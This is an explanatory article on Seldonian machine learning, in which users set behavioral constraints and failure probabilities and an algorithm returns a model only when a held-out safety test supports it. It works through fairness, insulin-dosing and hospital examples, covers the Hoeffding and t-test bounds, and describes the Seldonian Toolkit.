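# Machine learning with user-specified behavioral limits and statistical guarantees

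## Why is it hard to forbid a behavior when training a model?

In machine learning with user-specified behavioral limits, the user of a training algorithm states what the trained model must not do. The algorithm returns a model only if a statistical test shows, at a confidence level the user has chosen, that the model complies. The best-known methods of this kind are Seldonian algorithms, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and their collaborators introduced in the second half of the 2010s. Early applications were grade prediction and insulin dosing, and researchers have since applied the idea to language models.

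A university that screens applicants by predicting their grades from entrance exams wants accurate predictions, but it must prevent them from being too high for men and too low for women. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, trained three standard kinds of model on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, each with nine exam scores and a grade point average for the first three semesters. All three models had this bias, though nobody had asked for it. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page. To forbid the bias, an admissions officer would have to work out where to put that instruction in an ordinary training algorithm.

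### How training produces a harm nobody asked for

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns inputs into outputs. If it sorts cases into categories, such as malignant and benign tumors, it is a classifier. If it chooses actions, such as how much insulin to inject before a meal, it is a policy. Training is a search among possible models for the one that scores best on some objective. In symbols, the algorithm looks for

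θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ,

where θ stands for one model, Θ for the set of models the algorithm may consider (the feasible set), and f for the objective. For grade prediction, f might be the average squared error with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.

The algorithm can only estimate f from the training data, because f is an average over everyone the model could ever be applied to, including next year's applicants. The estimate tends to make the chosen model look better than it is, because the search picked the model that looked best on those same data. Statisticians therefore check the model on held-out data, which play no part in choosing it.

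If the held-out records are independent samples, meaning that each comes from the same population and none influences another, they can also be used to estimate how far off the estimated error rate might be. Suppose a classifier wrongly clears 80 of 1,000 held-out patients. The best guess at its true error rate is 8%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the data that lies above the true value with a stated probability. Here the 95% bound, by the usual normal approximation, is about 9.4%. With 8 errors among only 100 patients, the best guess would still be 8%, but the bound would rise to about 12.5%.

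Unwanted behavior can also arise without bad luck in sampling. Thomas and colleagues built an artificial example in which an algorithm predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for their résumé. Applicants come from two groups of equal size. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The straight line with the smallest squared error predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score, so the average prediction is ⅔ for group A and −⅔ for group B. On average, the predictions are a third of a point too low for group A and a third of a point too high for group B, a gap of 0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3.

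The gap in this example comes from the objective, which is to minimize squared error. When résumés are noisy, the line with the lowest squared error pulls every prediction toward the overall average, so predictions are on average too low for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one. The usual causes of unfairness are absent, since neither group is a minority, the records are unbiased, and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. More data would not help either, because −0.67 is the gap for the best line given unlimited data.

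A user who worked this out might fit a separate line for each group. That requires knowing each new applicant's group, which résumés often omit. It also requires enough training records from both groups. In a second artificial population, with five training records per group, separate lines still left an average gap of 0.42.

### Penalties, hard constraints and chance constraints

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to a weight λ times a term that grows with the unwanted quantity. The penalty has almost no effect when λ is near zero and almost entirely outweighs accuracy when λ is very large. In the applicant example, Thomas and colleagues found that λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap below 0.1. They could find this number because they had invented the population and could draw a thousand fresh training sets for each weight they tried, whereas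 a real user has only one. An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), considers a user whose guess is off by a factor of two. At 2.45 the gap stays well above 0.1, and at 9.8 the gap is small enough but the predictions are less accurate than they need to be.

Multiobjective methods compute the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and the gap, but the user must still choose one. Even a well-chosen weight penalizes only the gap in the training data. If the sample is small, a model with no gap on that data can still have a large one among future applicants.

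Later work on neural networks strengthens part of this argument and weakens part of it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Their example is minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalized version, cos x + c·sin x, is lowest at one end of the range or the other. Any weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take repeated training runs. The search took seven full runs for a network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. They also object that a penalty hides the requirement, because lowering the weight relaxes the limit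 but looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues show, however, that the user may not have to guess the weight. In the Lagrangian approach, the user states the limit and the weight adjusts itself during training, rising while the model breaks the limit and falling when there is room to spare. They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target. The self-adjusting version did so at 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They grant that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. The complaint that nobody knows the weight has therefore lost some of its force since 2019. The complaint about sampling remains as strong, because the method gives no assurance about new data, and they acknowledge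 that a model can meet its limit in training and break it in use.

With a hard constraint, the user removes harmful models from the feasible set Θ before the search begins, rather than just discouraging them. This works well where people understand the system in detail, and control engineers have long used such methods to keep machines out of dangerous states. For most learned models, the user cannot identify which ones to remove. Someone training a neural network to steer a robot cannot look at millions of parameters and tell which settings would lead it to injure a person. In the applicant example, the acceptable lines are those with a gap below the limit, but identifying them requires knowing the true distribution of aptitudes and résumés.

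Chance constraints, which date from the 1950s, accept that no model may be perfectly safe. They keep any model whose probability of causing harm is low enough:

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here W is the situation the model will face, g is above zero when the model does harm in that situation, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of harm. The classic version requires the probability distribution of W, which the user usually doesn't know. Some variants need only a set of candidate distributions, or the ability to draw samples, but they tend to assume that the problem has a convenient mathematical structure. In 2019 Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle their applicant example. Robust optimization has a similar weakness. It looks for models that do tolerably well in every plausible environment, but most such methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments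 that contains the real one.

### Moving the burden from user to designer

All of these remedies require knowledge that the person applying the algorithm is unlikely to have. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the designer, who creates the learning algorithm and is typically a machine-learning researcher, from the user, who applies it to a problem. The user could be nearly anyone, such as a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, or a medical scientist. On the UMass Amherst page, the researchers write that when a model behaves badly, people should ask how a designer could have built an algorithm that let the user avoid the outcome, rather than "what did the user do wrong".

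They propose making assurance the designer's job. The user specifies what counts as undesirable and what probability of failure is tolerable. The designer must supply an algorithm that, for any limit of the kinds it accepts, has at most that probability of returning a model that breaks the limit. A chance constraint limits how often a given model does harm, whereas this requirement limits how often the algorithm, given randomly drawn training data, returns an unacceptable model. A designer can establish that the algorithm meets this requirement without knowing the distribution of any particular user's data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the framework to language models, gives this as a main reason to use it, because the limit has to hold even though the distribution is unknown.

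The user then has fairly little to do. A medical researcher who wants to adjust an insulin pump need not know which settings would cause dangerously low blood sugar in a particular patient, and only has to mark the past blood-sugar traces where it happened. Users still have to choose a tolerance τ, which is how much of the undesirable behavior they will accept. Thomas and colleagues argue that a tolerance is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it comes in units the user understands. An admissions officer can judge whether a gap of 0.05 grade points is acceptable, but the meaning of a penalty weight such as λ = 4.9 depends on the squared error of a model that does not exist yet. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise describes the appeal as letting users state limits such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" instead of tuning weights.

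This seems right for grades, injuries and blood sugar. It is less convincing for quantities with no natural threshold. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties, but they think a penalty may suit these cases better.

Letting users define harm makes the algorithm harder to design, because it must work with definitions its designer never saw, using only the data the user provides. The designer also cannot guarantee that the algorithm will never cause harm, since an algorithm that had to be certain of this could never return a model.

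### Origins, name and stated limits

The idea grew out of the narrower problem of using records made under one policy to judge, with high confidence, how well a different policy would perform. Thomas (2015) took up this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Andrew Barto. The same year, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned such judgments into a training method. The user sets a floor on performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then returns either a new policy, with at most probability δ that its performance is below the floor, or "No Solution Found". Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh worked at Adobe Research, and one of the test cases was choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, using data from a Fortune 20 company.

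That early version treated only poor performance as undesirable behavior. A marketing department could require a new policy to earn at least as much as the old one, but could not separately forbid anything else the policy might do. The 2017 preprint removed this restriction by letting users supply their own measures of undesirable behavior, and demonstrated the approach on grade prediction and simulated diabetes treatment. The version that *Science* published in November 2019, three years after the journal first received the manuscript, added classifiers and a comparison with existing fairness methods. Its acknowledgments credit the policy-improvement work with starting this line of research.

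The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people. Thomas says in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* (2019) that these laws fail partly because they require certainty, which leaves the robots unable to act. Seldon instead reasons about safety in terms of probability.

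Thomas and colleagues presented their algorithms and experiments as proof of principle and did not recommend deploying the resulting models as they stood. The framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and it does not prevent undesirable behavior that the user never considered. If a university limits only the gap between men and women, for example, the algorithm may still return a model with a large gap between applicants from rich and poor families.

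## What does the user write down, and what is promised in return?

A user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies training data and one or more behavioral constraints. A behavioral constraint has two parts. One is a measure of undesirable behavior, g, which gives every model a number: zero or less if the model is acceptable, more than zero if it is not. The other is a failure probability, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

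Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the whole training set, such as all 43,303 student records. The learning algorithm, a, takes a data set and returns a model, so a(D) is the model trained on D, and g(a(D)) is that model's score for undesirable behavior.

The training data, D, are the only source of randomness in this expression. A different sample of students would have led to a different model, but any given model either breaks the limit or doesn't, even if nobody knows which. Thomas and colleagues explain the condition by imagining a large number of complete training sets from the same population, with the algorithm run once on each. At most about 100δ% of those runs should produce a model that breaks the limit. Some training methods also use random numbers, such as the starting values of a neural network, and the UMass tutorial counts these as part of D.

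Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that calls at most 0.1% of malignant tumors benign. It sets g to the model's true rate of such errors minus 0.001, and δ to 0.05. For at least 95% of possible training sets, the algorithm must then return either a classifier within the limit or No Solution Found.

This condition is part of a larger statement, the Seldonian optimization problem:

arg max f(a), over all a in A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i from 1 to n.

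A is the set of algorithms the designer will consider, n is the number of constraints, and f scores algorithms, for example by the average accuracy of the models they return. Unlike ordinary training, this problem is a search over algorithms, which the designer carries out before anyone uses the result. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues ask designers only to meet the constraints while trying for a high f. Any algorithm that meets the constraints is Seldonian, even if it scores poorly on f.

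Each constraint has its own δ, so if a user sets five constraints at 5% each, the chance that the returned model breaks at least one of them could be up to 25%. To make all five hold at once with 95% probability, the user can combine them into one constraint, for instance by defining g as the largest of the five measures.

### Why the condition applies to the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues rejected the seemingly more natural requirement that the model be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, or Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe models. Nothing in this expression is random, because a given model θ is either in S or not. The probability is therefore one or zero, and the requirement reduces to "choose a model from S", which is again a hard constraint, on a set the user does not know.

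They also considered a limit on belief, B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, under which the algorithm may choose any model for which the data provide enough evidence of safety. One objection is that the set of permitted models would then vary with the sample, although the designer's goals do not. The more serious objection is that selecting from many models can make failure much more likely. Suppose 100 models all slightly exceed the limit, and a test wrongly clears each one 5% of the time. On average, five of them pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, and the algorithm will return one of those that did. The procedure therefore fails almost every time, even though each individual judgment meets the 95% standard. In general, the failure probability can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of models under consideration, which is enormous for a neural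 network.

This objection is strongest when the belief comes from a separate confidence bound for each model. A Bayesian probability computed from a correct prior would remain valid after selection, but the user would have to supply the prior, and the framework is largely meant to avoid asking users for such knowledge. The Seldonian condition applies to the single model returned after the search. A designer can meet it by testing one candidate on data not used to choose it or, if there are only a few candidates, by dividing δ among them.

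### Stating g without knowing its value

An admissions officer can explain what a gender gap in prediction errors is, but doesn't know how large the gap is for a particular model. The interface therefore has to let users define g without computing its value, and researchers have built three kinds of interface that do this.

In the most basic kind, the user provides a sample statistic, written ĝ(θ, D), which is a recipe for estimating the quantity from data. For the grade predictions, the recipe is to pair a man with a woman, compute the model's error for each, and subtract one from the other. The result for a single pair is a poor estimate of the gap, but the expected value over pairs is exactly the gap, so the recipe defines the gap. With a tolerance of 0.05 grade points, g is the absolute value of the gap, minus 0.05. To handle the absolute value, the algorithm checks separately that the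 gap is not above 0.05 and not below −0.05, and gives each check half of δ. A user with a different idea of fairness can change the recipe, for example by subtracting the predictions themselves instead of the errors.

Using this interface requires knowing some statistics and writing some code. It also works only for quantities that have an unbiased estimator, one that is right on average. The ratio between two groups' acceptance rates has no such estimator. This limitation matters because a well-known rule of thumb in US employment law uses that ratio.

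Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the 2019 paper, proposed a more flexible interface, which UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes. The designer programs a stock of basic quantities in advance, such as the error rate among men, and the user types an expression that combines them:

`abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) <= 0.2`

FPR is the false positive rate. If the model predicts which students will average at least 3.0, FPR is the share of students below 3.0 whom the model wrongly predicts will reach it. The vertical bar restricts the calculation to one group, here men or women. The software subtracts the limit from the left-hand side to get g, puts a confidence interval around each rate, and combines the intervals into an upper confidence bound on g. Ratios are no longer a problem because only the separate rates need estimators.

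Seldonian ML, the website of the open-source Seldonian Toolkit, gives five definitions of fairness in this form. All five compare men with women, and "positive" means a prediction of high grades.

| Definition | What the expression compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of positive predictions | Smaller share at least 0.8 times the larger |
| Demographic parity | Share of positive predictions | Difference of at most 0.2 |
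| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | False negative and false positive rates | The two differences add up to at most 0.35 |

Some users cannot write an expression for harm but know it when they see it. For them, Thomas and colleagues use a score for outcomes. Let H be the record of one episode, such as a day of a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and let the user give it a score r′(H) of −1 if something bad happened and 0 if not. Then

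g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where E is the expected value, θ₀ is the policy now in use and θ is a proposed replacement. With these scores, g is simply the frequency of bad days under the new policy minus their frequency under the old one. If a patient now has dangerously low blood sugar on 8% of days, a new policy is acceptable when it keeps the figure at 8% or less. The score can also be graded. In the diabetes experiment a day's score was lower the more low blood sugar the day contained, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels.

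That version of g only forbids making things worse, so if the current policy is harmful, an equally harmful one satisfies the constraint. UMass points out that the user can replace the old policy's frequency with a fixed number, say 5%. This gives an absolute limit, though possibly one that no available policy can meet.

Labeling outcomes works best for recorded decisions, because the user only has to judge what happened. For a classifier, the user might have to judge every prediction the model could make about every record. A model that predicts a number has infinitely many possible predictions, so UMass assumes that the user writes a function to do the labeling, which means writing code again.

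### The Seldonian Toolkit's graphical interface

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents two Python libraries and a graphical interface that let ordinary software engineers use the framework. In its example, a model decides who gets a loan. The user requires the approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.15 and sets δ to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence.

The interface runs in a web browser. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*, the user uploads a table of data, describes its columns, and identifies the sensitive ones, such as sex or race. The user then builds each constraint by dragging blocks into a row. The blocks represent constants, arithmetic operators, the functions min, max, abs and exp, and statistical measures such as the positive rate. The user can click a measure to restrict it to a group. If the user selects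 both "female" and "race_white", the software computes the rate only from records where both are true. Five buttons fill in the fairness definitions in the table above, and the user can edit the result. Each constraint has a box for δ.

When the user presses "Submit", the interface only saves a specification file. Training happens afterwards in the toolkit's Python libraries. According to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* page, future releases will let people train and evaluate models without programming. Even starting the interface currently takes a few typed commands, whereas Thomas and colleagues had in mind a user like a child with a LEGO kit. The blocks prevent syntax errors, but they suit someone who already knows what a false positive rate is. The Seldonian Toolkit documentation presents this interface and a command-line version as examples, and leaves developers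 to design one for their own application.

The label on the δ box could mislead users. The documentation and Hoag et al. both call δ the "confidence level", but it is the acceptable probability of failure. A user who takes the label literally and enters 0.95 is asking for a guarantee that may fail 95% of the time.

Some harms do not fit into blocks. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. They think users should be able to forbid this, even though a non-expert would struggle to write the mathematical expression that does so. UMass lists plain-language instructions and demonstrations of good behavior as open problems.

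### What δ limits and what it leaves open

A harm rate of 5% and a δ of 5% are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital sets both as limits for a model that clears patients. The harm rate limits how often the model wrongly clears a patient, so an acceptable model can wrongly clear up to 50 patients in 1,000 on average. δ is the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks this limit, so on average up to five training runs in 100 can give the hospital a model whose true error rate is above 5%.

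Lowering δ to 0.1% would make the hospital more confident in the limit and require more data, but a model that wrongly clears 50 patients in 1,000 would still be acceptable. To protect more patients, the hospital has to lower the tolerance. UMass Amherst says the probability of undesirable behavior "will be no more than this user-selected probability". This is correct only if "undesirable behavior" means returning a model that breaks the constraint, but a reader could easily take it to mean harming a patient.

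The value of δ also does not limit how badly a run can fail. Models with error rates of 6% and 60% each count as one failure, although the 60% model is far less likely to pass a test on held-out data. In the worst case the condition allows, 95% of runs return a model that wrongly clears 5% of patients, and the rest return one that wrongly clears everybody. A patient's risk of being wrongly cleared, averaged over runs, would then be 9.75%. Some other methods instead limit this expected loss directly.

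The limit also applies to an average, not to each case. A model can overestimate half the women by a full grade point, underestimate the other half by the same amount, and show no gender gap. A user who cares about large individual errors can define the bad outcome as "a prediction off by more than one point" and limit how often it happens, but some students will still receive such predictions. The records determine what the average covers. In the diabetes simulations, each record is one day for one simulated patient, so the limit applies to an average across that patient's days, not across patients in general.

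### When the algorithm returns nothing

Thomas and colleagues add No Solution Found to the set of possible outputs and count it as safe by defining g to be zero or less for it. Without this step there might be no Seldonian algorithm, since there may be too little data to support any model, or the user may have asked for something impossible.

A user can make demands that no model can satisfy together. Among the artificial job applicants, group A's true aptitude averages two points higher than group B's. Suppose a user demands that the two groups have nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors. The gap in errors is the gap in predictions minus the true gap of two points, so if the gap in predictions is close to zero, the gap in errors has to be close to −2. Given both demands, a Seldonian algorithm should nearly always return No Solution Found.

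An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns No Solution Found is therefore Seldonian for every g and every δ. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on f to give such an algorithm a low score. The guarantee alone does not show that an algorithm is useful. That depends on how often it returns No Solution Found and on the quality of the models it does return.

Counting a refusal as safe makes most sense when there is an acceptable fallback, such as the dose a physician has already chosen. If the existing practice is bad, returning No Solution Found leaves it in place. Thomas and colleagues also concede that the formulation may not be viable when a decision must be made and there is no default.

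The more surprising consequence concerns the models that the algorithm does return. Consider 1,000 training runs of a hypothetical algorithm with δ set to 5%:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| No Solution Found | 900 |
| Acceptable model | 60 |
| Model that breaks the constraint | 40 |

The algorithm meets its guarantee because only 40 of its 1,000 runs (4%) end in an unacceptable model. But only 100 of those runs returned a model at all, so a user who receives one has a 40% chance of getting an unacceptable model.

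This could happen if good candidates were hard to find. Suppose 80% of candidates break the constraint and 5% of those pass the test by luck, so 4% of runs return a bad model. The other 20% are acceptable and 30% of those pass, so 6% of runs return a good model, as in the table. In general, the share of returned models that break the constraint can be as high as δ divided by the share of runs that return a model. That limit is δ if every run returns a model and 2δ if half of them do. If δ is 5% and only 5% of runs return a model, every returned model could be bad without violating the guarantee.

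So the refusal rate affects how far to trust a returned model, as well as how often the algorithm returns one. In the grade-prediction experiment the algorithms returned a model every time, so the distinction made no difference there. A user with one data set sees only one run and cannot determine the refusal rate from it. The toolkit's Experiments library helps by plotting how often the algorithm returns a model at different sample sizes.

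No Solution Found comes with no explanation, so the user cannot tell whether to collect more data or give up on an impossible demand. The user may be tempted to adjust something and rerun. UMass warns that each rerun needs entirely new data for its safety test, because repeated tests on the same records give a bad model several chances to pass. Even with new data each time, δ limits the chance of returning a bad model only for a single run. If a user makes up to ten attempts, stopping at the first model returned, and every candidate breaks the constraint, the user could end up with a bad model about 40% of the time at a δ of 5%.

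### Exact and approximate guarantees

Whether an algorithm meets its stated δ depends on the statistical method its safety test uses. Some bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, hold for any distribution as long as the measurements are independent and lie within a known range. But these bounds are conservative, and on the artificial applicants, a Seldonian algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 training records before it returned a model more than half the time.

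Thomas and colleagues therefore define a looser category, quasi-Seldonian algorithms, whose bounds depend on reasonable but false assumptions. These bounds typically come from Student's t-test, which treats the average of the measurements as normally distributed. This is often close to true for large samples, and scientists routinely rely on it, including in high-risk medical research. The quasi-Seldonian version needed only about 10,000 applicants, and in those trials it still failed at a rate below δ.

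The approximation can go wrong when harm is rare. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 1%, a candidate's true rate is 2%, and the safety test has 100 held-out records. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 contains a harm. The sample then shows no variation, so the t-test puts the upper confidence bound at zero and the model passes. The failure probability for this candidate is therefore 13%, above the 5% the user allowed. Hoeffding's inequality would put the bound at about 12% and reject the model, but it would also reject a model that never causes harm unless the test had about 15,000 records. For outcomes that either happen or don't, an exact binomial calculation is also valid, and it would accept a model after 299 records without a harm.

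Users may not know which assumptions an algorithm makes, so Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state them. They also say that a designer should not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian just by adding the condition that averages be normally distributed, since in real problems they are only approximately so. They briefly considered, but did not pursue, an even weaker standard, under which nobody could use the algorithm's own data to show with high confidence that its model breaks the limit. An algorithm could meet that standard with any amount of data, but the standard reverses the burden of proof, because a small dataset provides little evidence against any model.

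At most, a proof establishes that a failure has probability δ or less, provided that the records are independent draws from the population where the model will be used, the estimators measure what they should, and the code is correct. Hoag and colleagues' description of the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing those requirements will be satisfied" is therefore too strong if read literally. If the safety test is a t-test, the proof has a further gap because the test relies on a normal approximation. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* uses such a test, and Seldonian ML lists running true Seldonian algorithms, as opposed to quasi-Seldonian ones, among the toolkit's planned features. By that account, the proof behind the toolkit's ordinary results is approximate.

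Researchers have worked on proving that the software matches the theorem. Slides from 2019 on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe a project to check a fairness test based on Hoeffding's inequality using HOL4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The goals are to verify the inequality, the algorithm that applies it, and the code that implements the algorithm. A complete proof would rule out mistakes in all three, but it would not show that the data came from the right population or that the user chose a sensible limit.

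## How does the algorithm decide whether to return a model?

Most Seldonian algorithms work in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose a single model, the candidate. This step is candidate selection.
3. Use D₂, the held-out data, to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. This step is the safety test.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

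UMass warns that this is not the only Seldonian algorithm. Others meet the same guarantee without splitting the data. But Thomas and colleagues used the four-step design for grade prediction, and Hoag and colleagues built the toolkit around it.

### Why the test needs its own data

Suppose a hospital doesn't split its data and tests a model on the same 1,000 patient records it was trained on. A flexible enough model can memorize the right answer for all 1,000, so it passes the test even if it would wrongly clear half of all new patients.

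Less flexible models have a milder version of the same problem. The formulas in the safety test assume that each held-out record gives an independent measurement that is right on average. This is true if nobody used those records to choose the model. If the search used them, the model's result on one record depends on all the others, and the average will tend to look better than the model's true performance. Thomas and colleagues give this as the reason for splitting the data in their 2017 preprint.

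There is no settled rule for how much data to hold out for the test. Too little candidate data produces a poor candidate, while too little test data makes the confidence bound too loose for even a good candidate to pass. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of their data for candidate selection and 80% for the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reserved only about 5% for the test in one experiment. The kind of model probably explains much of this difference, since a linear model with nine weights needs far fewer examples than a language model with three billion parameters.

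### The safety test

The test starts from m held-out measurements of the candidate's undesirable behavior. Their average, ḡ, is the best estimate of g, and the test adds a margin to it. Thomas and colleagues use two formulas for the upper confidence bound, U. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = ḡ + b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where b is the width of the range in which every measurement must lie. Student's t-test gives

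U = ḡ + t·σ̂/√m,

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the measurements and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.65 for a large sample and δ = 0.05). Both formulas require independent measurements, and the t-test also assumes that their average is normally distributed.

Suppose a hospital will accept a model that wrongly clears at most 10% of patients. It sets δ to 0.05 and holds out 1,000 records. Each record counts as 1 if the model wrongly clears the patient and 0 otherwise, so b is 1. The Hoeffding margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.039, so the upper confidence bound on the harm rate is the observed rate plus about 3.9 percentage points. The model passes if it wrongly clears at most 61 of the 1,000 patients.

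The t-test is more lenient because its margin depends on how much the measurements vary. With 85 wrongly cleared patients, the margin is only about 1.5 percentage points and the bound is just under 10%, so the model passes, but with 86 it fails.

The Hoeffding test's limit is 61 rather than 85 because its guarantee holds for any distribution. A model with a true rate just above 10% would pass the Hoeffding test less than once in 100,000 attempts, although the hospital was willing to accept one in 20. It would pass the t-test about 6% of the time, slightly more often than δ allows. The Hoeffding test also rejects many good models. A model with a true rate of 8% is acceptable to the hospital, but it would pass the Hoeffding test only about 1% of the time, compared with 74% for the t-test.

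Hoeffding's inequality requires even more data when measurements can vary widely, because its margin is proportional to b. If grades and predictions both lie between 0 and 4, the difference between a man's prediction error and a woman's lies between −8 and 8, so b is 16. Shrinking the margin to the tolerance of 0.05 grade points would require about 190,000 pairs of students. The Brazilian data had far fewer students, and Thomas and colleagues used only the t-test version for the grade predictions.

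### Why an unacceptable model rarely gets through

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Call the candidate θc. The algorithm returns an unacceptable model only if g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0. When both are true, g(θc) is greater than U, so the true value lies above its own upper confidence bound. Therefore

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(g(θc) > U) ≤ δ.

The equality holds because No Solution Found counts as safe, so only a returned candidate can break the constraint. The last step holds because U is a valid upper confidence bound, which depends on the split. Once D₁ has determined the candidate, D₂ is still a fresh sample, so the bound is too low with probability at most δ. This holds for any D₁, so it also holds overall.

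This argument does not depend on how the candidate is selected. The guarantee would hold even if the optimizer were faulty or the candidate were picked at random, though the algorithm would then return No Solution Found more often. The argument also works for any valid bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* proves its guarantee this way for a t-test, assuming the estimates are normally distributed, and offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative when the estimates lie within a known range.

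### Choosing a candidate that will pass

Candidate selection looks for the most accurate model among those it predicts will pass the test, because the most accurate model overall would often fail. To make the prediction, it applies the test's formula to D₁ but uses the number of records in D₂, which determines how wide the margin will be. The search needs no other information about D₂. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *CandidateSelection* reference page, the code for this step receives the candidate data and the length of the held-out dataset.

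The prediction tends to be too optimistic. The search tries many models on D₁ and favors those that happen to look good there, so the winner usually does worse on new data. UMass compensates by doubling the margin, which it calls a "hack". A model then counts as likely to pass if

ḡ₁ + 2·t·σ̂₁/√|D₂| ≤ 0,

where ḡ₁ and σ̂₁ come from D₁ and |D₂| is the number of held-out records. The safety test itself uses the ordinary margin.

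In the hospital example with a t-test, doubling means that the candidate's harm rate on D₁ must be at most about 7.3%, although a rate of 8.5% on D₂ would pass the test. Some extra margin would be sensible even if the search never overfitted, because a model with a true rate of 8.5% would have a higher rate than that in about half of all samples, and so would pass only about half the time. A model with a true rate of 7.3% would pass about 93% of the time.

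Other researchers inflate the bound differently. For Hoeffding's inequality, the 2017 preprint multiplies the margin by √2. *Variants*, the documentation of one developer's implementation, suggests replacing the doubled margin with the sum of two ordinary margins, one based on the size of D₂ and one on the size of D₁. This makes sense in principle because both samples contribute error, but the margin can be very large. With 250 candidate records and 1,000 held-out records, the combined Hoeffding margin is 11.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 from doubling. Under a 10% limit, the search would predict failure even for a model that had caused no harm.

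The language-model version also adds two margins. Its training sees only a small batch of examples at a time, so it uses

K(δ) = 4·t_B/√B + 2·t_s/√n_s

as the multiplier on the standard deviation, where B is the batch size, n_s is the number of held-out examples, and t_B and t_s are the matching t quantiles. The factors 4 and 2 are not derived from theory. The researchers found that they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

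*CSPI-MT* (2024) comes closer to a principled prediction of whether a policy will pass the test. It covers policies that act when a score is above a cutoff, and it looks for a better cutoff than the current one. It uses the tuning data and the size of the test set to estimate each possible cutoff's probability of passing. These estimates are still unreliable when the tuning data are few and noisy, so its main method tests several cutoffs.

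### Searching near the limit

The search also needs a way to move from models that would fail toward models that would pass. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm gives each model a score, where lower is better. If a model looks likely to pass, its score is its mean squared error on D₁. If it looks likely to fail, its score is b² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit, where b is now the largest possible prediction error. No mean squared error can be greater than b², so every model that looks likely to fail ranks below every model that looks likely to pass. Among the models that look likely to fail, those with predicted bounds closer to the limit rank higher.

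The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* describes two options: a barrier of this sort, or gradient descent with the self-adjusting penalty weight of the Lagrangian approach. Gradient descent can swing back and forth across the limit when the constraint conflicts with accuracy, but the developers found that adding momentum reduced the swinging in every problem they tried. With either option, candidate selection always produces a candidate, even one that will probably fail the safety test, so only that test can lead to No Solution Found.

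This search is the slowest part of the algorithm. An ordinary least-squares line takes almost no time to fit, but here the computer has to search step by step for a line that is both accurate and likely to pass. Thomas and colleagues had no trouble with the search's speed in their experiments but thought it could become a problem with very large datasets.

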